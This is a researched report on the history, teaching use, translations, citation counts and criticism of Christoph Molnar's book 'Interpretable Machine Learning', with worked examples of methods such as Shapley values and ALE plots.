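# Reception and influence of Christoph Molnar's "Interpretable Machine Learning"

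## What is the book, and how did it come to be written and published?

Christoph Molnar's *Interpretable Machine Learning* is a book about understanding the predictions of machine learning models, which are programs that learn their rules from data. Its subtitle is *A Guide for Making Black Box Models Explainable*, where a black box is a model whose inner workings are too complicated for anyone to follow. Molnar, a statistician from Munich, began the book as a side project in 2017 and put the first chapters on a website that December. He has published it himself ever since. The full text is free online, and readers can also buy it as an e-book or a paperback.

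The book first explains what interpretability means and why people want it, then turns to models that a person can read directly, such as linear regression and small decision trees. Most of the rest covers model-agnostic methods, which work on any model because the analyst changes its inputs and watches its outputs. Another part covers neural networks. The book also includes example-based explanations, which use data points instead of numbers or curves to explain a model. These had their own chapter in the table of contents reprinted in KDnuggets' *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), but Molnar has since spread them over the other parts. The book focuses on tabular data, the kind that fits in a spreadsheet, and says less about images and text, according to a description that Durusau (2019) copied into a blog post, *Interpretable Machine Learning*, the day after version 1.0 came out.

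Nearly every method chapter follows the same plan, which Molnar sets out in the third edition's *Introduction*. These chapters begin with a summary, explain the method without mathematics, and then present the theory with its formulas. Molnar next applies the method to real data, discusses its strengths and weaknesses, and lists software for it. He says the book is meant to help readers decide whether a method suits their project, not to advertise the methods. He deliberately leaves out the newest methods because he thinks nobody could keep up with them and that the established ones prepare a reader to judge the rest.

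### The methods on a small example

Suppose a bank trains a model on its past customers to predict the probability that an applicant will repay a loan. The model's inputs, called features, are the applicant's age, income, years in work and type of contract. If the model is a short decision tree, a clerk can follow the branches and see why it turned someone down. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a survey article that shares the book's main title, Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020) note that this kind of inspection stops working for deep trees or for regressions with hundreds of features. The bank then needs a post-hoc explanation, one that an analyst produces after training.

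Some methods are local, meaning they explain the model's prediction for one applicant. A counterfactual explanation answers a what-if question, such as whether the model would have approved this applicant with a permanent contract instead of a temporary one. In LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), the analyst generates many slightly altered copies of the applicant's data, collects the model's prediction for each, and fits a simple model to the results, with the closest copies counting most. The weights in that simple model serve as the explanation, though only for applicants much like this one.

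Shapley values come from game theory, where they are a rule for sharing a payout fairly among players who earned it together. Here the players are the features, and the payout is the gap between one prediction and the average prediction. Suppose a model has only two features, income and contract, and predicts a 40% probability of repayment for one applicant, compared with an average of 70%. Knowing the applicant's income alone would bring the prediction to 60%, and knowing the contract alone would bring it to 55%. Income therefore lowers the prediction by 10 points if it comes first and 15 if it comes second, an average of 12.5. The contract lowers it by 15 or 20 points, an average of 17.5. The two averages add up to the 30-point gap. With more features, the average covers every order in which they could join, and the number of orders soon becomes too large to work through. SHAP is the family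 of methods and software that estimates Shapley values.

Global methods describe the model's average behaviour over a whole dataset. For a partial dependence plot (PDP) of age, the analyst sets every applicant's age to 20, averages the predictions, and repeats this for 21 and each later age. This creates unrealistic applicants, such as 20-year-olds with thirty years in work. Molnar and colleagues warn that a model never trained on such combinations can give misleading results for them. Accumulated local effects (ALE) avoid most of this problem. The analyst divides the age range into short intervals and, using only the applicants in each interval, measures the average change in the prediction from its lower edge to its upper edge. The analyst then adds up these changes to produce the curve.

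Permutation feature importance shows how much the model relies on a feature. The analyst shuffles the income column, so that everyone has somebody else's income, and checks how much the model's error rises. The method has the same weakness as the PDP when features depend on each other.

The neural network chapters cover saliency maps, which are heatmaps of the pixels that most affect how a network classifies an image. They also cover influential instances, the training examples that most affected the model.

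### Origin

Nearly everything on record about the book's beginnings comes from Molnar. After a master's degree in statistics, he decided against a doctorate because writing the thesis had been too stressful. He worked for a year at a financial start-up, then as a statistician in clinical research in Switzerland, where he worked four days a week and kept the fifth for side projects. He read a paper about LIME on one of those free days, he recalled in DataTalks.Club's *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a podcast interview given about a year and a half after he began writing full time. Statisticians usually build models they can interpret, and he had felt he was losing that habit as he moved into machine learning. LIME seemed to offer a way to use a complex model and still have some understanding of it.

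Molnar looked for an overview and did not find one. "No books, no tutorials, no overview papers, nothing," he wrote in the second edition's *Preface by the Author*. That is a little too strong, because *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) had already reviewed why researchers said they wanted interpretable models and the different things they meant by "interpretable". But that paper examines a concept, and would not have taught a reader how to apply a dozen methods or when to distrust them. In the third edition, Molnar claims only that there was no comprehensive guide.

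Molnar's CV puts the clinical job between January 2016 and August 2017. He created the book's online repository during that period, on 22 March 2017, according to ecosyste.ms' *Interpretable Machine Learning*, an entry in an index of open-source projects. He called the book *Explainable AI* for a while, but changed the title because he thought "explain" was a very strong word for what these methods achieve, though he uses the two terms almost interchangeably.

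### Publication

Molnar wrote the book in R, a programming language for statistics, with a package called bookdown that turns text and code into a website. The code computes the figures from the data and inserts them into the pages. He kept all of it public on GitHub, a site where programmers share and correct each other's work. In Leanpub's *Christoph Molnar, Author of Interpretable Machine Learning*, an interview recorded in January 2019, he said that he announced the first few chapters on Twitter and was surprised by the response. He has since said he is not sure he would have finished the book without that early feedback.

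From then on he added chapters one at a time. Readers who found a mistake could copy the repository, correct the text and send him the change, or just report the problem. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Molnar (2022) likened the process to software development. A few people contributed more than corrections. Verena Haunschmid, for example, wrote a section on using LIME for images.

Molnar later began selling the book on Leanpub, a platform for self-published e-books, to make it "a bit more official", and he also offered a print version. The website stayed free and often had newer material than the paid formats. In the source of the second-edition preface, Molnar kept a reusable notice for chapters that were on the web but not yet in the e-book or print versions. The third edition costs at least $24.99 on Leanpub, where its page also links to the free version.

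Technical publishers approached Molnar, but he turned them down after looking into how they worked. He did not want their strict schedules, he had heard that some of their editors were not very good, and his share of the royalties would have been much smaller. This left him without a copy editor, and English is not his first language, so he used DeepL, a machine translation service. He translated his English paragraphs into German and back into English, then compared the result with his original line by line and kept whichever he preferred. He rarely looked at the German. The double translation removed typos and put the commas in the right places.

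In the DataTalks.Club interview, Molnar called himself "quite lucky with the timing", since there was nothing on the market yet. The evidence partly supports him. Molnar and colleagues date the field's take-off to around 2015, based on Google searches and published papers, and his first chapters appeared about two years later. Serg Masís's similarly named *Interpretable Machine Learning with Python* was DataTalks.Club's book of the week in July 2021, when Molnar's had been online for three and a half years, though one rival is thin evidence about a whole market. Luck was probably only part of the explanation, and Molnar was early largely because he was willing to publish an unfinished book. Adadi and Berrada published a survey of explainable AI in 2018, and Molnar's book was not complete until February 2019. If he had waited until then to publish, he would have lost more than a year of his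 lead.

### Editions and licence

- 3 December 2017: version 0.1, the first release on the web.
- February to November 2018: versions 0.2 to 0.7, with new chapters on Shapley values (February), counterfactual explanations (August) and ALE (November), among others.
- 21 February 2019: version 1.0, the first complete e-book, after extensive proofreading.
- 23 March 2019: version 1.1, with corrections, for e-book and print.
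- 2020: the year that the bibliographic record for Molnar (2020), *Interpretable Machine Learning*, gives for the paperback from Lulu.com, a print-on-demand service.
- Early 2022: the second edition, 318 pages, with Molnar as publisher in the library catalogue. Version 2.0 of the source bears the date 4 March. New chapters include one on SHAP.
- 13 March 2025: the third edition, 364 pages, which Molnar, in *Mindful Modeler*, his newsletter, announced the same day.

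The text is under a Creative Commons licence, CC BY-NC-SA 4.0. Anyone may copy, share and adapt the book, including by translating it, as long as they credit Molnar, do not use it commercially, and release any adapted version under the same licence. Molnar holds the rights, so he can still sell the text he gives away. The book's program code is under the looser MIT licence, which permits commercial use.

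### Doctorate and full-time writing

Molnar says he returned to university because of the book. He became a doctoral candidate at LMU Munich in October 2017, about seven months after he created the repository and two months before the first release. His thesis was separate from the book, and he planned it as a series of research papers on new methods. He hated writing papers as much as he enjoyed writing the book, where he could make jokes and use analogies. He submitted the dissertation, *Model-Agnostic Interpretable Machine Learning*, on 15 February 2022 and passed the oral examination on 6 July. The first examiner was Bernd Bischl, his co-author on the 2020 survey.

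By then he had left employment. Between June and December 2021 he spent a few months each in a research post and a consulting job, and quit both. Writing was the one constant he could see in his career. The book was earning a little money, and its readers might buy another. His CV lists him as a self-employed author from March 2022. About a year and a half later he said he was earning less than he had as a doctoral student but did not regret it.

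Molnar later wrote a separate book on SHAP because visitor statistics for the first book's website showed that the chapters on Shapley values and SHAP were by far the most popular. His homepage, *Christoph Molnar*, now announces a book in progress on tabular foundation models, which are large pretrained models that make predictions from spreadsheet-like data without further training.

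## Who uses the book, and in which languages?

On the opening page of the third edition, Molnar calls his book "a go-to resource for interpreting machine learning models". He writes that instructors use it in their classes, data scientists in industry rely on it for their daily work, and students have messaged him that it was essential to their theses. Published university syllabuses confirm the claim about teaching. The claim about industry is harder to check, since companies rarely announce what their staff read. Molnar may have better evidence on this than anyone else, because in the README, the introductory file of the book's repository, he invites people who use the book as a reference to write to him about what they use it for.

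Some mentions of the book are stronger evidence of use than others. A catalogue or bibliography entry shows that somebody thought the book relevant. A lecturer who recommends it expects at least some students to open it, and one who assigns it wants the whole class to read it.

### University courses

Badri Adhikari assigned the book at the University of Missouri–St. Louis in spring 2024, when the department first offered a course on interpretable machine learning. The syllabus lists the second edition as "required, not optional", and the course topics correspond to its chapters. The course description also includes sentences from the book's summary. Students were assigned chapters, summarised them in concept maps, and took short quizzes based mainly on the readings and lectures. Later in the course, Adhikari spent more time on concept-based methods, which look inside a neural network for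 ideas that a person would recognise. One example was research on the chess-playing program AlphaZero.

The University of Hong Kong's *SDST4612 Interpretable Machine Learning* (2025), a catalogue entry for a statistics course, also relies heavily on the book. It is the only title listed under "Required/recommended reading", a heading that doesn't specify whether students must read it. The topics run from linear regression and decision trees through partial dependence plots to example-based explanations and neural networks, much like the contents of the book's earlier editions. The university allots 100 hours to reading and self-study and 36 hours to lectures. It is not offering the course in 2025–26 or 2026–27, so the entry documents only a plan to use the book.

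The University of Cambridge's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is a master's module for at most 20 students. Molnar's book is the only textbook on its recommended reading list, which also includes two survey papers and some online courses and tutorials. The book suits part of the module well, since students have to understand LIME, counterfactual explanations, and the link between SHAP and game theory. It is less helpful for other topics, such as large language models and mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations a network performs internally. Most of the mark comes from a project in which each student reimplements and extends a research paper, and a student could probably do well on it after reading only a few of Molnar's chapters.

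The University of Edinburgh's *Explainable Machine Learning* (2025) is an online course for people who already work in industry. Molnar's book comes first on the reading list, ahead of a paper by the course organiser, Vaishak Belle. The university justifies the course by saying that data scientists often struggle to tell explanation methods apart and "end up using industry standards such as SHAP". The course therefore covers six techniques, at least five of which are in Molnar's book: SHAP, partial dependence plots, counterfactual explanations, anchors (if-then rules that keep a prediction from changing), and deletion diagnostics, which show how a model changes when one training example is left out. Edinburgh is not running the course in 2025–26.

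The bibliography for Vladimir Estivill-Castro's course on explainable AI at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona lists the book first among three general works, but no chapters are set for particular weeks. Estivill-Castro links to the Leanpub page, where the e-book is for sale, although the same text is free on Molnar's website.

On a University of Wisconsin–Madison resource page from August 2025, Peter Cruz Parrilla recommends the book to beginners and advanced practitioners for self-study. Cruz Parrilla estimates that it takes 25 to 35 hours, including time to explore the examples, and values it partly for explaining how classic machine learning models work, which is a secondary aim of the book. The page lists statistics, linear algebra and calculus as prerequisites, whereas Molnar thinks readers should be able to follow the intuitive explanations at the start of each chapter without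 any mathematics.

Chalmers, a technical university in Gothenburg, started a course on interpretable AI in January 2026 that has no textbook. Mattias Wahde, who teaches it, provides lecture notes and links to papers and web resources. The course's focus may explain why it doesn't use Molnar's book. Wahde concentrates on models that people can read directly and on the dangers of using black boxes indiscriminately, whereas most of the book is about explaining black boxes after training.

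These courses show that instructors in places as far apart as Missouri and Hong Kong use the book. They are little help in estimating what share of instructors use it, because a search for the title mostly finds courses that name it.

Adhikari, Cambridge and Edinburgh all have their students program in Python, but Molnar wrote the book in R and told DataTalks.Club that it has no Python examples. The lecturers presumably use it for the explanations and get their code elsewhere.

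Hong Kong and Edinburgh date the book to 2020 and Cambridge to 2022, but all three link to Molnar's website, which now shows the third edition. Molnar has since rearranged the text. He removed the part on example-based explanations, which matches a topic in the Hong Kong course, and replaced the cervical cancer dataset with one about penguins. Old reading lists still work because the book is free online, but a lecturer who refers to a chapter by number may send students to the wrong one.

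### Software

Many data scientists are more likely to come across the book in a software manual than on a reading list. The user guide for version 0.22.1 of scikit-learn, a widely used Python library for machine learning, gives two references for partial dependence plots. One is *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, a standard textbook by Trevor Hastie, Robert Tibshirani and Jerome Friedman. The other is section 5.1 of Molnar's book, which covered these plots in the first edition.

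The scikit-learn developers also credit Molnar's book as the inspiration for one of their worked examples. In it, they train two models on bike rental data, one of the datasets Molnar uses to demonstrate his methods, and draw partial dependence plots for both. They add individual conditional expectation plots, which show a separate curve for each data point instead of the average. This example is better evidence of influence than the reference in the user guide, because the developers built something on the book. Neither the example nor the reference shows how many of the library's users went on to read the book.

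Molnar has also written software of his own. *iml: An R package for Interpretable Machine Learning* (Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl, 2018), a short paper in the *Journal of Open Source Software*, presents a package that combines many of the book's model-agnostic methods. The user puts a trained model and some data in a single object. The package can then compute permutation feature importance, draw partial dependence plots or estimate Shapley values, among other things.

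The paper on iml, Molnar's R package, came out the year after the book's first chapters, while he was still adding to the book, and the book's code came to use the package. A reader who knows R could repeat a chapter's analysis on other data. But because Molnar wrote both the book and the package, iml is better evidence of how he wanted people to use the book than of how many people used it that way.

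### Industry and official bodies

There is little public evidence from companies. On the book's Leanpub sales page, Sai Teja Pasul, a data scientist at the American department store chain Kohl's, calls it "a life saver" for interpreting models and especially praises ALE plots. This is an example of the use that Molnar describes, but a sales page is unlikely to include criticism.

Organisations that serve practitioners have also recommended or featured the book. KDnuggets, a data science website, recommended it in 2021. appliedAI, a German organisation that helps companies adopt AI, lists the second edition in the reference library of its TransferLab, with the book's own summary as the abstract. DataTalks.Club, an online community of data scientists, made it book of the week, and members started 66 question threads, which Molnar answered. That is a fair amount of engagement with a technical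 book, though many of those asking may not have read it yet. This attention makes it believable that some data scientists rely on the book daily, but it isn't direct evidence that they do.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, includes the book in its Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI. The OECD states in a disclaimer that neither it nor its member countries vet or endorse the tools. The entry repeats Molnar's description of the book and lists no use cases, only an invitation to submit one. The listing is therefore weak evidence that governments use the book.

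Someone also shared the book on the Alignment Forum, a site where researchers discuss how to make advanced AI systems do what people intend, in a post titled *[Book] Interpretable Machine Learning*. This single post is little evidence of wider interest among people who work on AI safety.

### Readership

The book's GitHub repository had 4,575 stars and 1,015 forks, according to an undated count in the OECD entry. A star works like a bookmark, and a fork is a user's own copy of the repository. These counts indicate public interest and are large for a book, but they don't measure readership. Most people who read the website have no reason to visit the repository, and some who starred it may never have read a chapter. Forks also include copies that readers make to send Molnar corrections.

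Molnar has visitor statistics for the website from Google Analytics. In the interview with DataTalks.Club, he said that the chapters on Shapley values and SHAP were visited far more than the rest, but he gave no totals. He thinks SHAP is also the most popular method in the field and that people do not find it very intuitive. Both its popularity and its difficulty would lead people to look for an explanation, and some of these readers probably found the chapters by searching the web for SHAP, without having heard of the book.

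This fits how Molnar expects people to read the book, which he describes in the *Introduction* as "more of a reference book" that need not be read from cover to cover. He advises newcomers to start with the chapters on interpretability, its goals and the available methods, because these give them a "map" on which to place each technique. Visitors who go straight to SHAP miss this overview. Molnar would choose SHAP if he could use only one method, because it is so versatile, but he warns against always relying on a single one. Edinburgh's course organisers had much the same worry about data scientists in industry. Adhikari's students, who worked through the chapters in a set order, probably read the book in an unusual way.

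### Translations

The book's licence lets anyone translate it and put the result online, but not sell it. On a page for would-be translators, Molnar offers to link to any translation he hears about, even of a single chapter. The page lists versions in Indonesian, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Spanish and Vietnamese. There may be others, because the list depends on people writing to him.

Chinese readers have at least two free versions. Mingchao Zhu, whose GitHub profile lists Fudan University, translated seven chapters, totalling more than 200 pages. The translation includes the three science-fiction stories that used to open the book but omits the part on neural networks. It follows the plan of the first edition except that it includes SHAP, which Molnar counts among the second edition's new chapters, so Zhu probably worked from the website between the two editions. In the preface, Zhu keeps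 the original licence and tells readers where they can buy the English e-book and paperback.

A volunteer group called ApacheCN began the other version, *可解释的机器学习* ("Interpretable Machine Learning"), in August 2019. It has a longer table of contents than Zhu's translation and includes the neural network chapter. The volunteers thank Baidu's machine translation service alongside Molnar, so they probably machine-translated at least part of the text. They urge contributors to translate boldly and not to worry about mistakes, since the server keeps earlier versions. When the volunteers last changed the project, in January 2021, they still described it as being in translation, and they have since archived it, so it would be unwise to count it as finished.

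A Chinese version is also on sale, although the free licence does not permit sales. The Taiwanese bookseller Tenlong lists a translation in simplified characters, the script of mainland China, alongside the 2020 English paperback, and a second edition of that translation alongside the 2022 paperback. Tenlong names no publisher or translator and gives no licence terms. But the subtitle, which means roughly "a guide to understanding the interpretability of black box models", matches the one in Zhu's online repository, so the printed book is probably Zhu's translation.

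The publisher would have needed separate permission from Molnar to sell the translation lawfully, and from Zhu too if the text is Zhu's. Its second edition suggests an ordinary publishing contract, but doesn't prove there was one.

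## How often is it cited, and why do the counts disagree?

Public citation counts for Molnar's book range from 238 to more than 16,000. Only the lower figure has a date and can be traced to a database. It comes from Rankless, a website that charts citation data, which showed 238 citations on its page for *Interpretable Machine Learning* in June 2026. This is the best dated count for the book itself, but it is almost certainly far too low. It covers a single database record dated 2020, whereas catalogues and bibliographies date the book to at least four different years.

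The figure of 16,000 comes from YesPress's *Christoph Molnar - ML Interpretability Author*, an undated promotional profile. The writer attributes it to Google Scholar and gives it as a headline statistic about Molnar, as the book's total when he finished his doctorate in 2022, and as the book's total today. The last two can hardly both be right, especially as the writer adds that "the citations keep climbing". Google Scholar profiles show a total for all of an author's works at the top, and a hurried reader could mistake that for the book's total.

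There are other reasons to doubt the citation figure. The writer also credits Molnar's newsletter, *Mindful Modeler*, with more than 16,000 subscribers, a figure that appears on the newsletter's own page, so the citation figure could be a copying mistake. The writer gets the order of events wrong too, saying that Molnar began his doctorate before the book and finished it before he tried and quit his last two jobs.

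Neither Molnar nor LMU Munich seems to have published a Google Scholar total that would resolve the disagreement. The profile mentions the third edition, so the writer must have worked on it in 2025 or later and probably used a number from that time. A count of more than 16,000 citations may be roughly right for a recent date, whether for the book or for all of Molnar's work, but it is hard to believe for 2022.

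A third count falls between these two but leaves out the book. On 1 February 2024, Exaly, a website with citation statistics for researchers, listed 1,136 citations for 14 publications by Molnar. The short paper on iml, his R package, had the most, with 396. A medical study of ankylosing spondylitis, a form of arthritis that affects the spine, had 220, and the 2020 survey with Casalicchio and Bischl had 151. This list is another sign that Rankless misses many citations, since it would be odd if a software paper had 396 by early 2024 and the book that explains the same methods had only 238 when Rankless counted them more than two years later.

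### How references go missing

When a journal publishes a paper, the publisher normally sends the reference list to Crossref, a non-profit that registers DOIs, the permanent identifiers for publications. The publisher includes the DOI of each cited work where it knows one. For the other references, Crossref's software searches its records for a work with similar details and adds that work's DOI if the match seems close enough. Databases then collect these links and add others they find, including OpenAlex, the free database from which Rankless takes its data. OpenAlex defines its citation count as the number of times other works have cited a work, but in practice it counts only the citations it has attached to one record.

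Molnar's book fits badly into this process because it doesn't appear to have a DOI. An academic publisher would probably have registered one. Molnar gives readers a reference to copy when they cite the book. In the second edition's source, it lists his name, the year, the title, the edition and a web address. The current version in the README adds an ISBN but no DOI. Molnar's own bibliography includes DOIs for many of the papers he cites, even one from 1977, which lets software link those references to the right work reliably.

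The Rankless page also lists the code w64894780 in place of a DOI. DOIs begin with "10.", whereas OpenAlex numbers its own records with a W followed by digits. The record therefore probably has no DOI, and OpenAlex must have matched most of the 238 citations by other details, such as the title and the author.

Those details vary a good deal from one list to the next:

- 2019, with no publisher, in the list of Molnar's publications on LMU Munich's website.
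- 2020, published by Lulu.com, in BibBase, a service for online bibliographies.
- 2022, second edition, published by Christoph Molnar in Munich, in hebis, a German library catalogue.
- 2022, second edition, published by "Amazon" in Brétigny-sur-Orge, a town near Paris, in a Slovak university's library catalogue.
- 2025, third edition, with no publisher, in the README.

The three ISBNs in these entries differ, as is normal for separate editions. A librarian would soon see that the entries describe one book, but software that compares text may create several records for it. Suppose 40 papers cite the 2020 paperback, 35 cite the second edition, and 25 cite only the website. If a database had a separate record for each, anyone who looked up only the paperback would think that 40 papers cite the book, when 100 do. If the software couldn't match the website references to any record, those 25 citations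 would not appear anywhere.

Google Scholar depends less on DOIs. Its software searches the text of papers, theses and reports for references and tries to group the different versions of a work. Authors can also merge duplicate entries on their profiles by hand. Its totals are usually higher as a result, though they are harder to check because Google doesn't release the underlying data.

### A citation credited to a book review

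Software can also link a reference to the wrong work. When Matejová and Paralič cited Molnar's book in a December 2025 paper, Crossref's automatic matching gave the reference the DOI of Sinha's (2024) *Book review*, a two-page review of the book in the management journal *Metamorphosis*. Any database that relies on Crossref's link counts this as a citation of Sinha's review instead of Molnar's book.

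The review's full title makes the mistake easy to understand. It consists of "Book review" followed by Molnar's name, the year 2020, and the book's title and subtitle, which is nearly everything an ordinary reference to the book contains. If the book has no DOI, Crossref's software has no correct record to choose, and the review may be the closest match it can find. For a journal article, the volume and page numbers might have ruled out the match, but references to whole books rarely include them.

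Nothing in this explanation is specific to Matejová and Paralič's paper, so the same thing has probably happened to others, but there is no public count of them. EconPapers, an index of economics research, listed no citations for the review in March 2025, but that was nine months before their paper came out. EconPapers also takes its citation data from a service that specialises in economics, which would miss most papers on machine learning. Crossref's count for the review would be a better test. Two-page book reviews attract very few citations, so if this one had dozens, most would presumably be meant for Molnar's book.

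Citations of the book could also be credited to Molnar's other publications. The iml paper and the 2020 survey each have a DOI, list him as first author, and include the words "Interpretable Machine Learning" in the title. LMU Munich's website lists the book with only his name, the year 2019 and those three words, and software would have little chance of matching such a reference to the right work. Some of the 396 citations that Exaly counted for the iml paper may be citations of the book.

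### Rankings of the field

Molnar's book is missing from two citation rankings of the literature on explainable AI. *A Bibliometric Analysis of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Shrinivasa, Swamy and colleagues, 2026) lists the ten most cited of 1,521 publications collected from OpenAlex. A 2020 survey by Arrieta and colleagues came first with 8,402 citations. Cynthia Rudin's 2019 paper, which argues for using interpretable models in high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes, had 8,270. The LIME paper was fourth with 4,905, and a paper on anchors by the same lead author was tenth with 2,030.

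A record with 238 citations has far too few to make this list, though it is well above the sample's average of 123. Shrinivasa and colleagues' search terms included "interpretable machine learning", so their search could have found the book. But they then discarded records with incomplete information, which could easily have excluded a self-published book.

The ranking also gives some idea of how large a complete count might be. Shrinivasa and colleagues found that surveys and reviews ranked especially high, which they attributed to the need to organise knowledge in a fast-changing field. Molnar's book meets the same need, so it would be surprising if it had only a small fraction of the surveys' citations. But 16,000 citations by 2022 would have been nearly twice what OpenAlex later showed for the most cited paper on the list. Google Scholar counts more citations than OpenAlex, so the comparison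 doesn't disprove the claim, but it makes the early date look even less likely.

Jacovi (2023), in *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature*, used a different database, Semantic Scholar, to collect 5,199 papers in December 2022, and listed the works they cited most in each field. When computer science papers in the collection cited other computer science works, 1.4% of the citations went to the LIME paper and 1.0% to the paper that introduced SHAP. The tenth work on that list received only 0.4%, but Molnar's book does not appear on that list or on the list for any other field.

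Jacovi did not exclude all books, since *The Book of Why*, a popular book on causality, is among the most cited works of philosophy. Molnar's book may have had fewer citations than the computer science papers on the list, or Semantic Scholar may have split its citations among several records. Jacovi's published lists are too short to show which explanation is right.

### What papers cite it for

Rankless sorts the citing papers by subject but doesn't record why they cite the book. Of the 238 citations, 138 come from researchers in artificial intelligence, 21 from computer vision and pattern recognition, and 14 from information systems. Finding the reasons requires reading the papers, and no published study seems to have done this systematically. Individual cases can show how people use the book, but not which use is most common.

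An early case is *Proposed Guidelines for the Responsible Use of Explainable Machine Learning* (2019), which recommends interpretable models and several kinds of testing for systems on which lives may depend. In a section on definitions, it says the field does not yet have a clear taxonomy or precise vocabulary, and it lists Molnar's book among several works that have grappled with the question, including Lipton's paper. The citation shows that Molnar discusses what interpretability means, but not what he concludes. Some later papers cite the book in much the same way, in brackets with several surveys. The 2019 list also includes *Interpretable Machine Learning: Definitions, Methods, and Applications*, another similar title that matching software could confuse with Molnar's.

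Authors who cite the book for a definition of interpretability may be crediting Molnar with someone else's work. In earlier editions, he defined interpretability as the degree to which a person can understand the cause of a decision, and attributed this to the computer scientist Tim Miller, who had taken it from Or Biran and Courtenay Cotton. Molnar's alternative definition, the degree to which a person can consistently predict a model's result, comes from Been Kim, Rajiv Khanna and Oluwasanmi Koyejo. Molnar names Miller and Kim as his sources, but readers of a paper that cites only his book wouldn't know this. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence: Insights from the Social Sciences*, the Miller paper that Molnar drew on, is one of the ten computer science works on Jacovi's list, so Miller at least has been recognized.

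The book is also cited for methods it didn't introduce. Scikit-learn's user guide cites it for partial dependence plots, which come from Jerome Friedman's *Greedy Function Approximation: A Gradient Boosting Machine*. That paper is first on Jacovi's list of the mathematical works that mathematicians in the field cite most. Someone who cites Molnar for these plots is recommending his explanation of them.

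## What have reviewers, readers and researchers criticised?

Published reviews of Molnar's book contain almost no criticism. Sinha's two-page review from 2024, which has been mistakenly cited at least once in place of the book, describes the contents part by part and recommends the book without naming any faults. Sinha gives the price as 6,690 rupees but doesn't mention that the text is free online. Sinha also repeats Molnar's description of ALE plots as "a faster and unbiased alternative to PDPs" without examining "unbiased", the most disputed word in the book.

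Giulia Cademartori, of the University of Genoa, reviewed the book in one paragraph for an EU-funded online library. Its main praise, that Molnar explains the methods in depth and discusses them critically, comes almost word for word from the book's blurb. No journal seems to have published a longer or harsher review of the whole book. Most of the criticism comes from readers and from researchers who study particular methods.

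### Readers' complaints

By January 2026, 100 people had rated the book on Goodreads, giving it an average of about 4.2 out of five stars. Forty gave it five stars, 42 gave it four, and only four gave it fewer than three. The sample is small and self-selected, and readers who quickly gave up on the free online version probably didn't rate it. Goodreads also pools ratings of different editions, so a rating of the half-finished 2018 text counts as much as one of the third edition.

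The 22 written reviews are more useful than the star ratings. Most readers praise the clear, informal style, and several say the book saved them from reading dozens of papers. Leanpub quotes one of these reviews on its sales page. A few readers also point out faults, and Molnar has since made changes or published work relevant to most of them.

| Date of review | Complaint | What Molnar did later |
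| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2018 | No gradient-based methods, such as DeepLIFT | Added a part on neural networks, including saliency maps |
| December 2018 | A little wordy, and perhaps better as several books | Wrote a separate book on SHAP and shortened the introduction |
| August 2022 | Says too little about how SHAP values are calculated, and has no code notebooks | Wrote the SHAP book with Python code and revised the SHAP chapter |
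| November 2022 | Leaves terms such as "unbiased" undefined and some formulas poorly annotated | Made the mathematics more consistent in the third edition |

There is no sign that Molnar made these changes because of the reviews. He wrote the SHAP book, for example, because the website's SHAP chapters were popular. The complaint about wordiness came from a reader of an unfinished draft, two months before Molnar released the proofread version 1.0.

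The complaint about SHAP was only partly fair, because the second edition set out KernelSHAP, one way of estimating SHAP values, in five steps. But KernelSHAP is slow, and the developers of the main Python package have since stopped using it. In the third edition's *SHAP* chapter, Molnar explains the faster permutation method with a four-feature example. He adds the features to a coalition one at a time in a random order, records how much each changes the prediction, then repeats this in reverse order. The package does this for ten random orders by default. He gives only a rough idea of TreeSHAP, a fast method for models made of decision trees, and admits, "I haven't fully understood the full version myself." Readers who want more can buy *Interpreting Machine Learning Models With SHAP* (2023), which has Python examples throughout.

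Another reader wrote in November 2022 that Molnar's R package and the code on GitHub had made it easy to produce plots for a publication. The code was in R and was not provided as a notebook.

### An error in the examples

None of these reviewers mentions what was probably the book's worst mistake. Molnar used cervical cancer data for many of his classification examples and coded the outcome the wrong way round, so all of the interpretations were reversed. Features described as raising the predicted risk of cancer actually lowered it in the model. He had already corrected mix-ups between "healthy" and "cancer" in two chapters for the second edition.

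On the opening page of the third edition, Molnar says he replaced the cancer data with penguin measurements because they are more accessible. Elsewhere he has acknowledged the coding error and said he no longer thought the cancer data suited the book. The error didn't affect the methods, so a reader could have learned how to draw a PDP correctly even though the chapter's interpretation of one was wrong. But a curve with the wrong sign looks as convincing as one with the right sign, and most readers don't know enough about cervical cancer to notice the mistake.

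The other changes in the third edition are modest. Molnar added introductory chapters on the goals of interpretability and the available methods, as well as chapters on two specific methods. Ceteris paribus plots show how a single prediction changes as the analyst varies one feature. LOFO (leave one feature out) measures how much the error rises when the analyst retrains the model without a feature. He also studied the correlations in his example data more closely and put tips and warnings in boxes, where readers who skim are more likely to see them.

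### Are ALE plots "unbiased"?

The most detailed criticism that names the book comes from Ulrike Grömping, a statistician at the Beuth University of Applied Sciences in Berlin. In *Model-Agnostic Effects Plots for Interpreting Machine Learning Models* (2020), she objects to Molnar's advice to prefer ALE plots to PDPs in most situations. She also notes that Molnar calls ALE plots "unbiased" without explaining what this means, unlike Daniel Apley and Jingyu Zhu, who introduced the method.

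To see why the definition matters, suppose a model multiplies two features that are always equal and spread evenly between 0 and 1. When both have the value v, the prediction is v², so when both are 0.8 it is 0.64.

To draw the PDP for the first feature, the analyst sets that feature to v in every row and leaves the second unchanged. The second feature averages ½, so the curve is the straight line v/2, which gives 0.4 at v = 0.8. That value is an average that includes cases that never occur, such as 0.8 paired with 0.1.

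For ALE, the analyst looks only at rows where the first feature is close to some value z. The second feature is then close to z as well, so a small increase in the first raises the prediction by z times that increase. Adding up these changes from 0 to v gives:

ALE(v) = ∫₀ᵛ z dz = v²/2

At 0.8 this is 0.32. (Software then moves the whole curve up or down so that it averages zero, which doesn't affect its shape.)

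Neither curve matches the actual prediction, and neither is meant to. The ALE curves for the two features are identical and add up to v², so ALE splits the actual predictions equally between them. The two PDPs add up to v, which is too high everywhere except at 0 and 1. But the model uses the first feature only as a multiplier, and the PDP correctly shows this as a straight line. The ALE curve bends because the second feature rises with the first. Each method correctly answers a different question, so calling either one "unbiased" means little until the author says which question it is.

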